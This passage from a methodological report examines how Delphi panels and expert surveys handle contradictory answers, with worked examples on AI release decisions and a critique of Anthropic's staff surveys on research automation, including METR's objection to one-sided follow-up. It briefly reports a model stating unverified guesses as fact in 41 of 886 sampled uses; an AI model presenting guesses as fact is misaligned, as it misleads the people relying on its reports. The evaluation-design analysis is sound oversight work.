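| *Median, round one* | 90% | 90% | 5% | 80% |
| Ada, round two | 90% | 90% | 45% | 80% |
| Ben, round two | 90% | 50% | 5% | 40% |
| Carla, round two | 50% | 90% | 5% | 40% |
| *Median, round two* | 90% | 90% | 5% | 80% |

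The gap between the highest and lowest answers has halved on every statement, which a typical Delphi report would count as progress. But all three members were coherent in round one, and none is in round two. If they keep moving halfway each round, they will end up almost unanimous on 90%, 90% and 5%, which can't all be right.

Means are safer because, if everyone starts out coherent, a member who moves the same fraction of the way towards the panel's mean on every statement stays coherent. But people rarely move so evenly. If Ada accepted the panel's mean of 32% for "both" and kept her 90% for each of P and Q, she would contradict herself.

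An experiment in Linstone and Turoff's book shows how strongly a group can influence its members' answers. M. Scheibe, M. Skutsch and J. Schofer had a class of 21 transport planners rate the importance of nine planning goals over four rounds. The further someone's answer was from the most common one, the more likely they were to move towards it. The feedback was mostly histograms, because the fast pace discouraged people from writing down reasons. Those who conformed most reported more difficulty exchanging ideas through the feedback and were less satisfied with the process.

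Scheibe and colleagues worried that anonymity had allowed some people to give in "only on paper" while keeping their original views. On a panel with linked statements, that could look like incoherence. If Ada gives in to the majority on whether to release the model but still believes it is dangerous and poorly safeguarded, her answers will conflict even though her actual views haven't changed.

### When to stop

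Many Delphi studies stop when enough answers fall within a narrow range. Scheibe and colleagues suggest stopping when the distribution of answers stops changing, which lets a lasting disagreement show in the results. They add up the absolute differences between the histograms from two rounds and halve the total, because one person changing an answer lowers one bar and raises another. For one goal, this gave six changes among 21 people between the first two rounds (29%) and two changes between the next two (10%). They treated anything below 15% as stable, because about 15% of people changed their answer even when it already matched the most common one.

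This test compares answers to one statement at a time, so it misses changes in how each member's answers fit together. Suppose Ada accepts P, Q and "hold the release", Ben accepts only P, and Carla accepts only Q. In the next round, Ada and Ben swap their answers on the release. Ada now accepts both reasons for holding the model back but would release it, and Ben would hold it back while accepting only one of them. The test measures no change because the histograms are identical, but two of the three members have become incoherent. Organisers should also count the incoherent members after each round.

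### Accuracy and agreement

In a 1999 review of the experimental evidence, Gene Rowe and George Wright found that Delphi groups were more accurate than simply combining individuals' separate answers in 12 studies, less accurate in two and about equal in two. Delphi groups were also more accurate than ordinary discussion groups in five studies, less accurate in one and tied in two. But Rowe and Wright found no consistent evidence that Delphi was better than other structured group methods. Many of the experiments also used students rather than experts.

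Rounds can also produce agreement without improving accuracy. Suppose three experts predict that a model will score 10, 20 and 30 on a test, and it actually scores 40. If the highest and lowest predictions move halfway to the median, the predictions become 15, 20 and 25. The spread has halved, so the experts seem more certain, but their average error is still 20 points. Scheibe and colleagues cite work by Norman Dalkey and others showing that if a group reaches consensus too quickly, its error can grow relative to the spread of its answers.

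Discussion doesn't always produce agreement. Forecasters in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament argued for months and hardly changed their views. For many strategy questions, nobody can check whether a change of mind was an improvement. Scheibe and colleagues couldn't test accuracy in their study because the importance of a planning goal has no correct value. The amount of risk a developer should accept has no correct value either.

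### The Policy Delphi

Turoff introduced the Policy Delphi in 1969 and published it in 1970. It is designed to draw out the strongest opposing views on a policy question rather than to reach consensus, so that a decision-maker can see all the options and the evidence for each. Turoff thinks a policy question has no experts, "only informed advocates and referees". He recommends the method for groups of 10 to 50 people, often as preparation for a smaller committee.

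Members agree on what the issue is, list the options and take initial positions. They then give their reasons, judge one another's reasons and reconsider the options. This would take about five rounds, but most organisers manage with three or four by preparing the obvious issues and options themselves and asking for reasons at the start. With fewer rounds, arguments that members raise later get less scrutiny.

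Those reasons help organisers find contradictions because they show which premises a member relies on. Turoff also wants organisers to find out whether people disagree about an option because they are uncertain about its consequences or because their interests differ. He contrasts a Delphi with an ordinary poll that asks each department of an organisation for its budget over the next five years, where nobody answering has to consider whether the departments' plans fit together.

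Irene Anne Jillson's study of American drug policy, also in Linstone and Turoff's book, shows how a new statement can change the meaning of an earlier result. Support for legalising marijuana fell from 42% of her panel in the first round to 32% in the second. But 81% agreed with a statement she added in the second round, that personal use should be decriminalised. Someone who saw only the vote on legalisation might have concluded that most of the panel wanted to keep criminal penalties.

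Jillson also reported the answers of people who considered themselves policy experts separately from the rest, which revealed a split that a single average would have hidden. Among the policy experts, 70% wanted to require patients to stay in drug treatment for a minimum time, compared with 23% of the others.

### A European panel that changed between rounds

Ojanen and colleagues used a Policy Delphi to study European AI regulation. They told second-round participants only about general findings from the first round, partly because some participants were new and had no earlier answers to refine. This reduced the pressure to conform, but the 12 people who took part in both rounds could not revise their first answers.

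The study reports three levels of consensus: "low" (above 60%), "medium" (above 70%) and "high" (above 80%). If the panel is fixed and each member is consistent, the earlier threshold result shows how many statements can be combined at each level without risk of contradiction.

That protection shrinks when the panel changes, because different people may support the first-round and second-round statements. The table shows how much of it remains if all 22 first-round members and all 19 second-round members answer, and 12 people are in both groups.

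| Consensus level | Votes needed in round one | Votes needed in round two | Largest protected set on a fixed panel | Largest protected set across the two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 14 of 22 | 12 of 19 | 2 statements | None |
| Medium | 16 of 22 | 14 of 19 | 3 statements | 2 statements |
| High | 18 of 22 | 16 of 19 | 5 statements | 3 statements |

A statement with high consensus can have up to four dissenters in the first round or three in the second. Two first-round statements and one second-round statement can have at most 11 dissenters in total, so at least one of the 12 returning members must have accepted all three. Adding a fourth statement removes this guarantee. With low consensus, the panel could support a statement in the first round and its exact opposite in the second without anyone changing their mind.

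Even within one round, these levels don't always measure acceptance, because Ojanen and colleagues pooled neighbouring points on the scale. They report high consensus (82%) that severe restrictions on larger AI models in the next few years were "neutral to unlikely". But that figure includes panellists who chose "neutral", and only 46% of the panel chose "unlikely" or "very unlikely". To use the threshold result, organisers would have to count only answers on one side of neutral.

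The experts' average ratings, from 1 to 5, show the gap mentioned earlier between what they wanted and what they expected.

| Development | How likely | How desirable |
|---|---|---|
| AI moves too fast for governments to keep up | 4.18 | 1.67 |
| Robust global AI governance by the end of the decade | 2.91 | 4.38 |
| New ways for EU citizens to take part in AI governance | 2.82 | 4.14 |
| A powerful European AI Office within five years | 3.23 | 3.91 |

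The experts thought global governance more desirable than likely, but they were less pessimistic about it than a phrase like "desirable but improbable" suggests. Eight of 22 thought it unlikely, six thought it likely and eight were neutral. Since 18 of the 21 who rated its desirability thought it desirable, at least four people considered it both desirable and unlikely. The published averages don't show the exact number.

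A panel can want something it considers unlikely without contradicting itself, unless it also accepts a rule such as "The EU should pursue only policies that are likely to succeed." If the experts accepted this rule and considered citizen panels unlikely to succeed, they would contradict themselves by recommending that the EU pursue citizen panels anyway. Organisers who want the experts' advice to take feasibility into account should ask them to vote on such a rule.

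### Eighteen large risks and no total

In Saeri and colleagues' study, experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm for each risk, from negligible to catastrophic. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses. On average, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if organisations and governments took no further measures against AI risks. The highest average was 21.5%, for AI with dangerous capabilities.

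The published figures put only loose limits on how likely the experts thought at least one catastrophe was. By the earlier rule for "at least one", the chance could be anywhere from 21.5%, the highest figure for any single risk, to 100%, because the 18 risks at 10% or more add up to at least 180%.

If the risks were independent, with 18 of them at exactly 10% and the other six at 5%, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 89%. Using the higher published figures for the five most severe risks raises this to about 93%. But the risks aren't independent, because some of the categories overlap and a race between developers could make several dangers worse at once. Saeri and colleagues warn that they didn't ask about the combined probability and that the outcomes are probably correlated.

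The uncertainty remains even if governments and companies take practical, cost-effective precautions. Five risks then stay between 11% and 12%, and the other 19 stay above 5%. The chance of at least one catastrophe could be anywhere from 12% to 100%. If the risks were independent and those 19 were at 5%, it would be about 80%.

It would have helped to ask each expert one more question, "How likely is it that at least one of these risks will cause a catastrophe by September 2030?" The answer would have narrowed this down and helped check whether the expert's other answers were consistent. The organisers could ask separately about a million deaths and about $100 billion in losses, because some experts may have been thinking mainly of money.

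Different experts also rated different risks, with between 34 and 163 people rating each one, which can make the results look inconsistent. Overreliance on AI and unsafe use of it ranked 20th in severity but eighth when all the experts could name their three greatest concerns. This difference could arise without any expert contradicting themselves. Saeri and colleagues suggest that people may have judged risks outside their own field by how easily those risks came to mind, or had concerns that the severity scale didn't capture.

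For ratings of who is vulnerable and who is responsible, the study required at least 90% of answers to be within one point of the median and more than 60% to be exactly on it. How well this rule protects against contradictions depends on the median. If the median is 5 out of 5, at least 90% chose 4 or 5. On a fixed panel, that protects sets of up to nine statements of the form "This group is at least highly responsible." If the median is 4, almost 40% could have chosen 3, so support for the same statement could be barely above 60%, which protects only pairs.

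### Legal measures that looked less feasible each time

*Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026) reports a Delphi closer in size to the panels discussed here. In January and February 2025, 24 American experts on AI technology and policy judged 11 categories of measures over three rounds. The experts considered most categories uncertain in both desirability and feasibility. The two most promising were incentives to find and disclose risks, and voluntary safety standards. Mandatory audits, mandatory safety standards and government restrictions on particular actors were among the least promising.

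By the end, the experts had become more sceptical about the feasibility of most categories. They may have learnt from their colleagues' arguments, or they may have moved towards the pessimists without being persuaded. Comparing each member's first and last answers with their written reasons could help show which happened. Organisers should also record desirability and feasibility in separate columns. Otherwise, a member who thinks that mandatory audits would work well but that Congress won't pass them could seem to oppose audits.

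Eighty percent of the European panel had rejected relying on industry self-regulation, but someone could consistently hold both that view and the Americans'. The Europeans were saying what EU policy should rely on, while the Americans were judging which measures held most promise when they thought comprehensive federal action was unlikely in the next five to ten years. The two panels also had different members.

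### What IDEA, Sheffield and Cooke do with an inconsistent answer

Structured elicitation protocols handle numbers more carefully than most Delphi studies, but they don't necessarily reveal contradictions. Suppose three experts estimate how many of 1,000 attempted cyberattacks will get past the first step and how many will succeed completely. Yusuf answers 200 and 300, which is impossible. His two colleagues both answer 500 and 100.

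In the IDEA protocol, somebody may notice Yusuf's mistake during the discussion held after the first private estimate and before the second. If nobody does, the averages are 400 and 167, which look sensible.

The Sheffield Elicitation Framework also starts with private judgments and a discussion. The group then agrees on what a rational, impartial observer would believe after hearing everything. A facilitator leads the process and can ask Yusuf about his figures. The group's final answers will probably be consistent, but readers will learn about his contradiction only if the facilitator keeps and publishes the original judgments.

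The risk analyst Roger Cooke developed a method that doesn't depend on agreement. Experts answer test questions whose answers the organisers know, and those who are well calibrated and informative get more weight. The method doesn't score whether an expert's other answers are consistent with each other. If Yusuf did so well that he got 90% of the weight, the combined means would be 230 attacks past the first step and 280 successes, so the panel's result would be impossible too.

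| Protocol | What happens to Yusuf's answers | Result in this example |
|---|---|---|
| IDEA | Colleagues may question them before he estimates again | 400 and 167 if nobody notices |
| Sheffield | The facilitator can question them before the group agrees on a judgment | Whatever the group agrees |
| Cooke | They count according to his score on the test questions | 230 and 280 if he has 90% of the weight |

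One version of Cooke's method sets the weights separately for each question, giving experts more weight where their answers are more precise. The combined answers can then contradict each other even if every expert is consistent. Suppose one expert expects ten attacks on hospitals, ten on power companies and 20 in total, and another expects 30, 30 and 60. If the experts have equal weight on the two parts, the averages are 20 and 20, which add up to 40. But if the first expert has 80% of the weight on the total, the average total is 28.

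Organisers can prevent Yusuf's mistake by asking what share of the attacks that pass the first step will succeed, instead of asking for the number of successful attacks. If 200 pass and half of those succeed, the total is 100, and no answer between 0% and 100% can produce an impossible result. This is a good way to build a model, but it removes a chance to discover that Yusuf has misunderstood something.

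*Cross-impact analysis*, which studies how one event would change the chance of another, makes it easy to add a consistency check. Dalkey's chapter in the 1975 book on Delphi covers inconsistent probabilities in these studies. For example, a panelist might give a major AI accident a 40% chance and strict regulation a 30% chance, but think regulation would be 90% likely after an accident. That implies a 36% chance of an accident followed by regulation, which is more than the 30% chance of regulation from any cause.

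### Cycles that disappear in the average

Some panels compare options two at a time, which is often easier than rating them all at once. Members may say how many times better one option is than the other, and the organisers combine the answers with a geometric mean. For two members, this is the square root of the product of their ratios. In this example, Marta and Jonas compare a pause, licensing and voluntary commitments.

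| | Pause compared with licensing | Licensing compared with voluntary commitments | Voluntary commitments compared with a pause | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marta | 3 | 3 | 3 | 27 |
| Jonas | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/27 |
| *Geometric mean* | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If a member's ratios are consistent, the three multiply to 1, because going round the loop leads back to the starting option. Marta prefers a pause to licensing, licensing to voluntary commitments, and voluntary commitments to a pause. Jonas has the opposite preference in each pair. Neither has a favourite option, yet their combined ratios multiply to exactly 1, so the panel seems to rate all three options equally.

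The organisers should look for cycles in each member's answers before combining them. A cycle occurs when a member prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. These are easy to count if members only choose the better option in each pair, because among any three options, either one beats both of the others or the three form a cycle. Suppose a member compares five policies, which win four, two, two, one and one of their comparisons. There are ten possible groups of three. The first policy beats both of the others in six of them, and each policy with two wins does so in one. The remaining two groups are cycles.

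Random choices would produce a cycle in 2.5 of the ten groups on average, so a member with two cycles is hardly more consistent than someone choosing at random. That member may find the policies equally good, so the form should allow ties.

The number of comparisons grows quickly with the number of options. Nine options, as in the transport study, require 36 comparisons and contain 84 groups of three. Scheibe and colleagues found paired comparisons so complex for participants that they cautiously accepted simple ratings as an approximation. A small panel can reasonably compare five options, which takes ten questions.

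### A round design that keeps contradictions visible

The organisers of a small panel can use the rounds to examine contradictions rather than smooth them over. The design below assumes they have already written linked statements and listed the impossible combinations.

| Step | What members do | What the organisers do |
|---|---|---|
| Private answers | Answer every statement and give a short reason | Save a copy that nobody can change |
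| Individual reports | See which of their own answers conflict, and say whether they would change one, reject the link or keep them all | Send everyone a report, including those with no conflicts |
| Reasons | Read the arguments for and against each statement | Show the reasons before any totals |
| Revision | Review all their linked answers together | Check the rows again, but don't force anyone to be consistent |
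| Panel report | See which majority answers conflict, and say which statement the panel should give up and why | Publish the contradiction along with the replies |

Each member receives a report of their own contradictions before seeing the panel's answers. A member who saw the panel's answers first might resolve a contradiction by adopting the more popular answer, and the organisers would not learn what that member thought. Sending everyone a report also avoids the problem METR found at Anthropic, where only the employees with more worrying answers received follow-up questions.

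When the organisers show totals, they should show how many members gave each complete set of answers, as well as the separate medians. For the earlier seven-member Panel A, they could report that three members accept P, Q and "hold the release", two accept only P, and two accept only Q. A member who finds one of these positions convincing can then adopt all of it and stay consistent. In a very small panel, these counts may reveal who holds which view, so the organisers should get the members' permission first.

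The vote on the final question may add little, because a consistent member already rejects at least one of the conflicting statements. On Panel A, the majority accepts P, Q and "release the model". The three members who want to hold the release will probably give up "release the model", and the others will probably give up whichever of P or Q they rejected before. Members' reasons can still show whether anyone's view depends on a fact that the panel could check. Members should also be able to reject the rule that links the statements, or to say that the contradiction should stand.

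The same people need to take part in every round. If someone leaves, the organisers should recalculate the earlier results without that person before comparing rounds. The report should give the number of incoherent members and the panel's contradictions, both before and after revision. The final percentages alone wouldn't show that a panel had gone from six incoherent members to none while its majority answers still conflicted.

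### Adding an AI model to the panel

Delphi studies have long used computers. Linstone and Turoff describe a version in which a program largely replaces the organisers and compiles results as members reply. This removes the wait between rounds, but the organisers must set the rules of communication beforehand, whereas a human team can adjust them during the study.

Speed and Metwally (2025), in *The Human–AI Hybrid Delphi Model*, tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as an extra respondent on questions about health and fitness. They first gave it the questions from six published expert consensus studies and told it to use only public evidence from before each study. It reached the same conclusion as the experts on 95% of the items. This is a weaker test than it seems, because the model may have learnt the published answers in training, and an instruction to ignore later evidence doesn't remove what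 it learnt.

In a new study, six doctors and the model then judged the same 20 statements about insomnia. The model agreed with the direction of the doctors' consensus on 95% of the statements, though its reasoning lacked their practical experience. Finally, two panels of six senior coaches and academics rated 143 statements about endurance training and 159 about strength and mixed training, while Gemini answered separately. The panels reached some form of consensus on more than 90% of the statements in a single round.

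The most useful idea for other panels is what Speed and Metwally call "conditional consensus", where experts give different ratings but their reasons show that they agree about when a statement holds. For example, an AI panel might split over "The developer should release the model" but agree on releasing it only to vetted hospitals. The apparent disagreement would then lead to a more precise statement. But a facilitator decides which cases qualify, and one eager for agreement could explain away a real conflict.

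Their other categories vary in how well they protect against contradiction. "Strong" consensus requires at least 75%, which on a panel of six means five votes and protects sets of up to five statements. "Operational" consensus covers 67% to 74%, which on the same panel can only mean four votes, or 66.7% rounded up. Ada's panel contradicted itself with that same two-thirds support.

The study measured whether people and the model agreed on each item, so it doesn't show that the model can find contradictions across linked statements. Its questions also had a large scientific literature behind them, unlike most questions about AI strategy. Agreement between an AI model and a panel of AI experts would be hard to interpret, since the model may have been trained on the panelists' articles. Asking a company's model whether that company should release its next model would create a conflict of interest.

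A panel can also use a language model for the more modest job of summarising comments. Saeri and colleagues used models to help summarise their experts' written feedback, but also gave the experts the original comments so that anyone could check whether the summary had left out an argument. A small panel should also share the original comments, especially objections that only one person raises.

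## Telling a real contradiction from a misreading or a slip

As Dan's answers showed, a slip, a misreading and a real contradiction can look the same on an answer sheet. So can a change of mind halfway through the form. Somebody has to ask the member which it was, and how they ask can change the answer. Anthropic's surveys of its own staff are a well-documented example of this effect.

### Sixteen employees and one question

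In February 2026, Anthropic's safety policy required it to make a formal case for safety once a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote researcher. The 16 employees surveyed about Claude Opus 4.6 were asked whether, given better tools, the model had a better than even chance of replacing such a researcher within three months. Their first answers appear in the system card, the report that accompanies a new model (Anthropic, 2026). Eleven said this was unlikely, three said it was likely, and two said it was already possible.

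Several of the last five had given other answers that surprised the organisers. Some doubted that the model could handle week-long tasks even with a person's help, and some said it had made them only slightly more productive.

Only the first of these comes close to a contradiction. Anyone who thinks a replacement for an entry-level researcher must manage week-long tasks can't also think that a model unable to manage them is already a replacement. But a senior engineer might get little help from the model with their own work and still think it could do a junior colleague's job.

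Anthropic questioned all five and concluded that they had either used a different threshold or changed their minds. Elsewhere in the card, it gives the result as 0 of 16, but also says that some respondents thought Opus 4.6 would already be at or near the threshold with sufficiently powerful tools. Both statements can be true if those respondents didn't expect such tools within three months, but Anthropic leaves readers to work that out.

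The 0-of-16 figure also includes the employee who never answered directly. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different". That is a good reason to discard the first answer, but it doesn't provide a new one. METR suggested reporting that one participant hadn't answered directly and that the other 15 put the chance below 50% after follow-up. METR dropped the objection from its updated review because it expected Anthropic to correct the wording.

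### What METR made of the survey

One of METR's more serious objections was that the lowest answer on the form was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so someone who saw a 1% chance had to tick the same box as someone who saw a 49% chance. If all 15 people had meant 40%, the published result would have been the same, but nobody would have called the risk very low. METR recommended adding an option such as "below 1%" or letting people write any percentage.

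METR's experiments on how AI affects programmers' productivity had also made it doubt that people can judge such effects accurately. It was especially sceptical of guesses about what a model could do with better tools when staff had hardly used the model.

It rated three other problems as minor: the small sample, the survey's framing, and the one-sided follow-up described earlier. The framing was a problem because staff read in the opening sentence that their answers would help decide whether the model needed a higher safety level. The table with the key question also described the capabilities as ones "that we don't expect to see" within three months, so employees knew what the organisers expected before they answered.

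In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger thezvi quotes similar criticism from Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who didn't expect the model to be dangerous. Ó hÉigeartaigh noted that only 11 of the 16 gave a clear answer at first, and saw potential for groupthink and social pressure.

METR still agreed with Anthropic that the risk of Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low. It relied on its own tests and on months of use without any credible report of the model automating a dangerous field. With only Anthropic's evidence, METR would probably have disagreed. Given METR's additional evidence, the survey's conclusion was probably right, but this doesn't show that the follow-up was sound.

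### The surveys before and after

Anthropic ran similar surveys for the models it announced before and after Opus 4.6.

| Model | People asked | First answers | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 18, mostly heavy users | Two called it a near-complete replacement, with caveats; none said it had crossed the threshold | None mentioned |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 16, from a wider range of jobs | Two said "already possible", three "likely", 11 "unlikely" | Only the first five |
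| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 18 | One said "already", four gave a 50% chance within three months | None |

In the first survey, two people called Opus 4.5 a near-complete replacement but denied that it had crossed the threshold. Their answers were consistent because the threshold required complete automation, though a quick check might have flagged them as a contradiction.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Opus 4.5 also sets out a rule for interpreting the survey: the model would count as below the threshold if fewer than half of the participants thought it could completely automate a junior researcher and the median productivity gain was less than threefold. Anthropic set no such rule for Opus 4.6. Under the old rule, the participants' first answers would have put Opus 4.6 below the threshold, since only five of 16 had said yes or likely and the median gain was twofold. Anthropic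 could have reported those five answers as they stood, with less reason to explain them away.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview reports respondents' first answers, without any follow-up. Anthropic suspected that a clarifying conversation would have lowered the numbers, as it had for Opus 4.6. That may be right, but the Opus 4.6 follow-up is weak evidence for it because Anthropic questioned only people whose answers could go down.

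Comparisons between surveys are also misleading when one publishes answers from before follow-up and the other publishes answers from after it. The first answers barely changed, from 5 of 16 to 5 of 18, although Anthropic considered Mythos Preview a much more capable model. Comparing the earlier survey's 0 of 16 after follow-up with the later survey's 5 of 18 before it makes concern appear to rise sharply. Even the first answers are only roughly comparable, because the participants and answer options were different.

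By April, the policy's threshold had changed as well. A model now met it if it could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers, or dramatically speed up AI progress, for example by doubling the pace. Someone who thinks a model can't replace an entry-level researcher should also think it can't replace the whole staff. But a model might be able to replace an entry-level researcher and not the whole staff, so the one employee who said yes could consistently agree with Anthropic that Mythos Preview was below the new threshold.

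In later system cards, Anthropic relies mainly on its staff's daily use of each model. For Claude Mythos 5, it supports its judgment with examples of failures from a sample of 886 uses, in 41 of which the model stated an unverified guess as fact. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, cites no staff survey on whether the model could replace a researcher. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic again gives daily use the most weight, and adds that its August risk report rated the risk from automated research as low, but with less confidence than before.

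Experience from daily work may be better evidence than a survey of 18 people, but outsiders can't check it for contradictions the way they can check the answers to even a flawed survey. In the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic describes its conclusion as one official's qualitative judgment, made after talking to employees and observing their work, and admits that the basis for it is hard to make clear to others.

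### What happens when only one side is questioned

Suppose four of 16 employees think a model could replace a researcher and 12 think it couldn't, but a quarter of each group marks the wrong answer by mistake. One of the four says no and three of the 12 say yes, so six people say yes. If the organisers question only those six, the three who answered wrongly correct themselves, which leaves three. That is one fewer than the true number, because nobody questioned the person who wrongly said no.

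Here is the same calculation for other panels, assuming that follow-up always brings out a person's real view.

| People who really think yes | First count | After questioning only those who said yes | After questioning everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 16 | 6 | 3 | 4 |
| 8 of 16 | 8 | 6 | 8 |
| 12 of 16 | 10 | 9 | 12 |

One-sided follow-up is sometimes better than none. In the first row, it changes the count from two too many to one too few. But it removes every mistaken yes and leaves every mistaken no, so the count is always a quarter too low. The organisers therefore miss more people as the number who really think the model is dangerous rises.

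If some employees imagined an easier threshold than Anthropic intended, some of the 11 who said "unlikely" may have imagined a harder one, such as replacing a senior researcher, though nothing suggests that any of them did. Some of the 11 may also have given other answers that seem inconsistent with "unlikely". Estimates of the productivity gain from Opus 4.6 went up to 700%, and several people thought the model had enough "raw power" for entry-level work. If the person who reported 700% also said "unlikely", there would have been as much reason to talk to them as to someone who said yes but gave a low estimate.

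The organisers can correct the bias by also questioning some of the people who said no. In the first row, ten people said no and one of them was wrong. If the organisers pick five of the ten at random, they have an even chance of finding the mistake. Because they question only half the group, they count any mistake twice, so their estimate is either three or five. That estimate is right on average, but questioning all ten would give exactly four, so with a panel this small it is better to question everyone.

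### How slips imitate contradictions

Even careful people sometimes tick the wrong box. Under the rule that the developer should hold deployment (R) if and only if the model has crossed a capability threshold (P) and its safeguards are inadequate (Q), a member who accepts all three statements is consistent. But if each answer has a 10% chance of being marked wrongly, this member will look inconsistent about 25% of the time.

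To get this figure, we add up the chances of each way the form can still look consistent. The chance of three correct answers is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 72.9%. In another 1.9% of cases, two or three slips produce a different consistent set of answers, such as accepting only P. In the remaining 25.2%, the answers break the rule.

| Member's real view | No slips | Slips, but still consistent | Looks incoherent |
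|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts P, Q and R | 72.9% | 1.9% | 25.2% |
| Accepts only P, or only Q | 72.9% | 9.9% | 17.2% |
| Rejects all three | 72.9% | 16.3% | 10.8% |

All these members are equally careless, but the one who accepts everything looks incoherent more than twice as often as the one who rejects everything. A member who rejects all three can wrongly tick yes for P and still have a consistent form, because rejecting R is compatible with accepting P alone, whereas any single slip by a member who accepts all three breaks the rule. The most worried members of a safety panel could therefore seem the most confused.

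All seven members of the earlier Panel A were consistent. With a 10% slip rate, at least one of them would look incoherent 80% of the time, and on average 1.4 would. Six would look incoherent in fewer than one in a thousand surveys, so such slips would be a poor explanation for a panel like Panel B, where six of seven members broke the rule.

Majority results are less sensitive to slips, because at least two members of a three-person panel must make the same slip to change a unanimous result. If all three really accept P, Q and R, their majority answers will still contradict each other about 8% of the time.

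Some mistakes don't produce a contradiction. A member who reads the scale backwards turns three yeses into three noes, which are also consistent. Adding a reversed statement such as "The developer should release the model" wouldn't reveal the mistake, because the member would answer that one backwards too. The organisers would find it only by talking to a member whose answers looked consistent.

### Estimating the slip rate

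The 10% rate is only an illustration. To estimate the real rate, the organisers can ask some questions twice, far enough apart that members don't remember what they ticked. If each answer has a 10% chance of being wrong, the chance that exactly one is wrong, and so the two differ, is 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1, or 18%.

The organisers can then calculate the slip rate from the repeated answers. If a share *d* of them differ, the slip rate is (1 − √(1 − 2*d*)) / 2. For example, if 18% differ, the slip rate is 10%, and if 5% differ, it is about 2.6%.

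A small panel gives only a rough estimate of the slip rate. If 16 members answer three questions twice, they produce 48 pairs of answers. With a true slip rate of 10%, about nine pairs should differ, but chance could easily make it four or 14, so the estimated slip rate could be anywhere from 4% to 18%. Members who remember their first answers will also bias the estimate downwards, while real changes of mind will bias it upwards.

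Repeating questions also helps with individual members. Psychologists use *true-and-error models*, in which each person has a real set of views and some chance of misreporting each one. Suppose Zoe accepts P and Q but rejects R. Before the survey, the organisers expected nine in ten members to accept all three statements and one in ten to really hold Zoe's contradictory views.

| | Really accepts all three | Really holds the contradictory views |
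|---|---|---|
| Share of members expected beforehand | 90% | 10% |
| Chance of giving Zoe's answers once | 8.1% | 72.9% |
| Chance of giving them twice | 0.66% | 53.1% |
| *Probability after one form* | 50% | 50% |
| *Probability after two forms* | 10% | 90% |

Contradictory members are rare, but they are nine times as likely as consistent members to give these answers, so after one form a real contradiction and a slip are equally likely. If Zoe gives the same answers again, a real contradiction becomes nine times as likely as a slip.

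This method separates random slips from stable answers, but a stable answer may still be a misreading. If Zoe thinks "hold deployment" means cancelling the model for good, she will probably still think so when asked again. The slip rate may also differ between statements, since a sentence with two negatives probably causes more mistakes than a simple one. A small panel rarely provides enough repeated answers to estimate a separate rate for each statement.

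### A follow-up protocol

The organisers should decide before the survey whom they will question, so that the results can't influence their choice. On a panel of up to about 20 people, they can question everyone. On a larger one, they can question every member whose answers conflict and a random share of the rest, chosen equally from people on both sides of the main question. A small random check can easily miss mistakes. If three of 11 unremarkable answers were wrong, questioning four of the 11 people at random would miss all three 21% of the time.

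Members shouldn't be able to tell from the invitation whether their answers conflicted. The interviewer should have no stake in the outcome, which rules out the person who wants to release the model and, ideally, anyone who reports to them. Even an outsider may not be independent. Anthropic made no redactions to METR's review, but under a pilot arrangement it could have vetoed publication.

The interviewer first asks the member to explain the question in their own words. For Anthropic's survey, the interviewer could ask "What would the model have to do for you to answer yes?" and then "What improvements to the tools did you have in mind?" Many misreadings will come out at this point, as some misunderstandings in CaML's polls did once people explained what they had been voting on.

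The interviewer should show the member the conflicting answers only after that. An employee who said that the model could already replace a researcher but couldn't handle week-long tasks can remove the conflict by withdrawing either answer. If the interviewer starts with the conflict, the employee may withdraw whichever answer seems less welcome, then reinterpret the question to justify the change. It is better to ask "These two answers seem hard to combine. How do you see them?" than "Did you really mean that it could replace a researcher?"

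The interviewer should ask about both conflicting answers, since the mistake may be in the less surprising one. They should then record the first answer, the final answer and the reason for any change, and classify the cause of the conflict.

| Cause | What the member might say | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| Slip | "I meant to tick yes for R." | The corrected answer, and one slip |
| Misreading | "I thought 'hold' meant cancel for good." | An answer to a different question, plus a new answer |
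| Different threshold | "I call safeguards inadequate if they ever fail." | The member's threshold, plus an answer using the panel's |
| Change of mind | "I've thought about it, and the safeguards are good enough." | Both answers, and a contradiction in the first round |
| Rejected rule | "The benefits justify a release even so." | Disagreement with the rule |
| Real contradiction | "I believe all three, and I can see that they don't fit." | A contradiction that still stands |
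| No direct answer | The member talks about something else. | A missing answer |

A second person should classify the interviewer's notes independently, because the same remark can fit more than one category. An expert who says "I was thinking of something easier" may be honestly reporting a misreading or politely backing down. If the two people disagree, the organisers should report the cause as unclear.

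The most important distinction is between a misreading and a change of mind. An answer to a misread question isn't evidence about that question, so replacing it improves the data. But an expert who changes their mind did hold the first view, and it may have been right. Anthropic's summary doesn't separate misreadings from changes of mind.

The published result can then show what happened at each step. For the Opus 4.6 survey, it would fit in two rows.

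| First answer | People | Questioned | Final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlikely | 11 | 0 | 11 below 50% |
| Likely, or already possible | 5 | 5 | 4 below 50%, 1 no direct answer |

A reader of this table would know that nobody had checked the 11 reassuring answers, and could compare the first answers with those from the next survey.

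## Turning contradictory answers into a recommendation

Even after the organisers have corrected slips and misreadings, the panel's majority answers may contradict each other, and someone still has to decide what to do with the model. This happens with the earlier Panel A, even though all seven members follow the agreed rule. Three members accept P (the model has crossed a capability threshold), Q (its safeguards are inadequate) and R (the developer should hold deployment). Two accept only P, and two accept only Q. P and Q each pass by five votes to two, but R fails by four to three.

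### How the counting rule decides the advice

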